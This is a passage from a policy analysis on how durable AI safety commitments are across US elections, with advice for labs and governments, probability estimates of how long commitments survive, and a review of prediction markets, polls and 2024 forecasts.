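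Finally, a law can fix the duty and let experts adjust the details. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes a possible model, a US Food and Drug Administration process for medical devices that change after they reach the market, in which the developer follows a change plan set in advance. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated frontier labs' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design, while the medical device rules rated well on accountability. These are one person's ratings, and most of the approved devices are far simpler than a frontier model. Still, the process shows that a regulator can permit frequent updates without giving up its authority over them.

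### Advice for labs

- **Put the most important promises in the legal framework.** California's act requires a lab to follow what it publishes there, while a lab can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes. This exposes the lab to fines, so it should choose a few promises it is sure it can keep.
- **Make promises narrow and easy to check.** Anthropic defended two specific limits on military use at great cost, but gave up a much broader promise to pause in the same week.
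- **Write conditions in at the start.** If a promise depends on what rivals do, the lab should state what happens when it doesn't know what they are doing. Anthropic's switch to weaker default safeguards matters mainly in that situation.
- **Give notice before removing a duty.** Labs have weakened rules days or weeks before they would have applied, which makes even a good technical argument look like an excuse.
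- **Keep the commitment separate from any one president.** Anthropic took down a page listing promises to Biden's White House but said it still kept them. A lab can make the same promise to the public, several governments and its customers.
- **Protect staff who report violations.** In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that forbids retaliation and lets employees ask informally whether something breaks the rules. Employees stay when governments change, and often know about a lapse long before a regulator does.

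### Advice for governments

- **Finish binding rules well before an election.** Rules completed after about August 2028 could be open to quick cancellation by the next Congress. If the FRONTIER Act became law in mid-July 2027, its 180-day deadline would fall in January 2028, which leaves some room for delay. If it became law in mid-March 2028, the deadline would fall in September, which is probably too late.
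- **Let more than one government enforce the law.** AT&T ended a data program nationwide because of California's net neutrality law, after federal regulators had repealed their own. State enforcement of a federal AI law could provide similar protection.
- **Preempt state laws only while federal duties are in force.** Preemption should start when developers have to comply with the federal rules, and end if Congress or a court removes them.
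- **Allow thresholds to move in both directions.** Officials should publish their evidence and take comments before any change, so that a new administration cannot quietly exempt the labs it favors.
- **Give the federal testing center a statute of its own.** The center survived Trump's return to office, but without legal protection it has had to rely on the goodwill of each commerce secretary.
- **Publish what labs have agreed to do.** The White House kept its 2026 testing framework secret, which makes it easy to abandon unnoticed. Governments can withhold the details of dangerous tests and still publish who has promised what, and until when.

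## Estimating whether a commitment will survive an election

A lab choosing between a pledge, a contract and a legal duty has to guess how likely each is to last. The guess will be rough, but writing it out in steps lets other people criticize each step, which they can't do with a general feeling that statutes last longer than pledges.

### Deciding what counts as survival

A forecasting question about whether a commitment will survive an election should name the duty, the date and the evidence. For example, on 20 January 2030, a year after the next inauguration, will the federal testing center have public agreements with at least five AI companies to test their models before release? The question "Will Trump's policy on testing AI models survive the 2028 election?" is too vague. If a Democratic president revoked the order of June 2026 and replaced its voluntary tests with mandatory ones,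 forecasters would disagree about whether the policy had survived.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* is a good model for a forecasting question. To count, a bill had to become law before 2026 and explicitly regulate AI systems, models or development. The question also listed what would not be enough and named a team to settle unclear cases.

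Evaluating a lab's promise requires checking both whether the words are still in the document and whether the lab has acted on them. After Congress cancelled the broadband privacy rule, some internet providers would have passed only the first check.

### Base rates and the chance of turnover

The next step is to find the base rate at which similar policies have ended. This has been about 5% per presidential term for executive orders and a little over 0.2% a year for state policies that voters narrowly approved. The starting estimate should be much higher for an order that the other party has campaigned against. The base rate for labs' pause commitments is also high, since four leading labs had weakened theirs by July 2026.

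The next step is to estimate the chance of turnover in whichever office can undo the policy. For an executive order, only the presidency matters. A federal statute is usually repealed only if its opponents control the presidency and both chambers of Congress. If they win the presidency with probability 0.5, hold both chambers in 40% of those cases, and repeal the statute in a quarter of the cases where they control all three, the probability of repeal is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.05.

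A 0.5 probability that the presidency changes party in 2028 is a reasonable starting estimate, despite the size of the Democrats' midterm win. The House changed hands at five midterms between 1990 and 2022, and the party that gained it won the next presidential election in three of those five cases.

Much of this doubt remains even when an election is near. On 1 September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* gave Democrats a 53% chance of taking the Senate, so a lab making plans then could predict the result little better than by tossing a coin. *Midterm Polymarket Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 64.5% by 20 October, with 91.5% for the House. Two weeks later, Democrats won 56 Senate seats.

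### A worked example

Suppose a president signs an order in 2027 that requires labs to report dangerous test results. All the numbers here are illustrative. The presidency changes party with probability 0.5. A president from the other party revokes the order with probability 0.6, and one from the same party with probability 0.1. The chance of revocation is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

so the order survives with probability 0.65.

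The election forecast has only a modest effect on this estimate. Raising the chance of turnover from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the chance of survival to 0.55. If the chance of turnover stays at 0.5 but a president from the other party is 90% likely to revoke the order, the chance of survival falls to 0.50. Forecasters may therefore learn more by studying how much the other party dislikes an order than by following the polls.

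Suppose a state law imposes the same duty and fails with probability 0.2. If the two failures are independent, both rules fail with probability 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, so at least one survives with probability 0.93.

But the failures are probably not independent. The administration that revoked Biden's order went on to support federal preemption of state AI laws. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* points out that a federal statute with an express preemption clause would make the legal fight over Trump's order against state laws moot. Suppose the state law's chance of failing rises to 0.6 if the president revokes the order. Both then fail with probability 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one survives drops to 0.79. The state law adds 14 percentage points to the order's 65% chance of surviving, half the 28 it would add if the failures were independent.

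Part of this drop occurs because the state law is now weaker, with its overall chance of failing up from 0.2 to 0.34. If the law still had a 0.34 chance of failing, but its failure were unrelated to the other rule's, the chance that at least one rule survives would be 0.88. So about 5 of the 14 percentage points lost come from the weaker law and about 9 from the shared political cause.

A less reliable backup can therefore be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. If a European duty fails with probability 0.4, for reasons unconnected with Washington, at least one rule survives with probability 0.86. In practice, European policy is connected with Washington, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. When adding a second safeguard, it is still useful to consider who could remove both.

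### Changes between elections

The calculation so far includes only the risk that an election ends the order. Suppose there is also a 15% chance each year that the sitting government drops the order because of a new model, an accident or pressure from industry. The probability that the order lasts the two years until the election is then 0.85² = 0.72, and the probability that it also survives the election is 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.47.

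Events can also bring in rules that no forecaster had listed, even when the same people remain in office. In May 2026, the Trump administration changed its position to support testing models before release. On 12 June it went further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

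### Will Congress pass a strong AI law in early 2027?

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the morning after the midterms, predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass "in the first few months of next year". Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and members of Congress had less reason to fear the AI industry's super PACs. Hashim thought Trump might sign such a bill, because the Republicans' defeat could discredit the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies would soften their opposition.

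In June, Hashim had been pessimistic about the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, writing in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and that Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) likewise judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the vote. Both articles were right. The election removed the obstacle Hashim had identified among Democrats, so the change of mind is reasonable.

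Whether the new forecast is right depends partly on what "passes" means. Sixty senators can send a bill to the president, but it takes 67 to override a veto. If Congress had a 40% chance of passing a strong bill by the end of April, and Trump had a 30% chance of signing it if it passed, the chance of a law would be 12%. These numbers are illustrative too. If the two steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 70% for a law to be more likely than not. That seems too high for Trump's signature, since he has vowed to veto Democratic bills and his adviser dismissed Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture four weeks after the vote.

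The first step is also in doubt. Two days after Hashim's forecast, the same publication ran *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), whose lead article expected the party to fracture. Some Democrats want moratoriums and protections for workers, while others would start with disclosure rules that states have already adopted. One party insider said, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the party was preparing bills on energy prices and product liability as well as frontier models. The energy and liability bills could take up time that a safety bill needs.

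Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, draws a discouraging parallel with social media. Starting in 2018, members of Congress from both parties spent roughly four years attacking the platforms in hearings but never agreed on what they wanted. The record in the states is similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

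On 1 December, Trahan was still updating the FRONTIER Act to give evaluators access inside the largest labs and let the government pause models (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). So a stronger bill is coming, with a sponsor in the new majority. A law by the end of 2028 looks much more plausible than one by the spring of 2027.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%. That was Polymarket's price on 30 May 2026 for a federal AI safety bill becoming law before 2027, as Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported. A similar contract on Kalshi stood at 17% a few days later, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*

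These prices deserve little weight. Traders had exchanged about $99,000 on the Polymarket contract since November 2025 and $7,100 on Kalshi's, so a single trader could have moved either price. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, Kalshi also counts a law only if it restricts products that use large language models, for instance by forbidding them or limiting how companies train them. A law that required safety frameworks and annual audits might therefore not qualify.

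The probability on Manifold's play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% by March 2026.

The most useful forecast for labs covers the whole of Trump's term. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). They made that estimate before Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and the midterms, all of which should raise the probability.

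### Polls and the 2028 candidates

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll published in October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A separate poll, cited in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found that 42% of registered voters considered limits on building data centers very important or their most important issue. A new president could address these voters' strong concerns about buildings, power and water without asking a lab to test anything.

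The likely candidates differ more clearly than the voters do. Vice President Vance argues that heavy regulation would help China and protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. When AI executives asked for oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse".

Several Democrats moved in the opposite direction that month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) collects their responses. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, wanted AI regulated like nuclear power or aviation, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois demanded immediate action from Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI models and issued an executive order on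 AI days later. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) links the order to his expected presidential campaign.

If any of these Democrats won, they might revoke or rewrite Trump's voluntary testing order, but testing would probably increase. If Vance won, the order would probably stay, and a strict statute passed in 2027 or 2028 might remain in force but rarely be used.

A statement made two years before a vote commits the speaker to little, though, and most of these came within days of a highly publicized resignation. Vance's Paris speech, for example, was a poor predictor of the administration's later policy on testing.

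### How predictions from 2024 turned out

Predictions about AI policy from around the 2024 election mostly came without probabilities, so one can only compare them with what happened.

| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trump will cancel Biden's AI order (Trump's own promise and the Republican platform) | Trump revoked it on his first day | Right |
| Trump may favor voluntary commitments like Biden's (Brookings, before the vote) | Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 | Right |
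| The AI Safety Institute might not survive (Washington Examiner) | It survived, under two new names | Too pessimistic, but "might" is hard to score |

Three days after the vote, Transformer called Senator Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation "dead" in a headline. That was also right, since no comprehensive federal law followed.

The forecasters predicted fairly well what the new president would do to existing policies, but the largest surprises came from the technology. None of their predictions included the same administration signing testing agreements with three more labs or forcing a company to withdraw a model.

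Probability forecasts can be tested more strictly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Polymarket's 53% for a Democratic Senate scores 0.22, and its October figure scores 0.13. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34% chance that a national law that could stop an unsafe model would be in force before 2026, which scores 0.12. Its 49% for such a law before 2027 will almost certainly score 0.24 in a few weeks. But this market had only four traders, and a handful of scores isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

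### Why the estimates stay rough

Forecasters have only one change of president to learn from. A forecaster who considered every probability of revocation equally plausible before Trump revoked Biden's AI order would now estimate that probability at two-thirds, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%. Replacing the 0.6 in the worked example with the low end of that range gives the order an 84% chance of survival, while the high end gives 46%. Older cases involving car emissions and net neutrality narrow the range only to the extent that AI resembles those issues.

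Outcomes can also be hard to classify. Newton recalls that Congress, in its years of anger at social media, achieved only a ban on TikTok, which nobody enforced. A forecaster who predicted that the ban would survive was right only in the sense that the law stayed on the books. In June 2025 Metaculus asked whether the US government would have formal veto power over the release of frontier AI before 2028, and *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) shows 72 forecasters giving it a 10% chance. A year later the government used export controls to get a model withdrawn, which may or may not count as a formal veto, depending on how one reads "formal".

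The hardest problem is that AI capabilities now change faster than governments do. Irwin and colleagues report that METR found capabilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If that pace continues, the 25 months until the next inauguration will bring as much progress as a full four-year term at the earlier rate. A safety commitment written for today's models could survive the 2028 election unchanged and no longer cover the most dangerous models.
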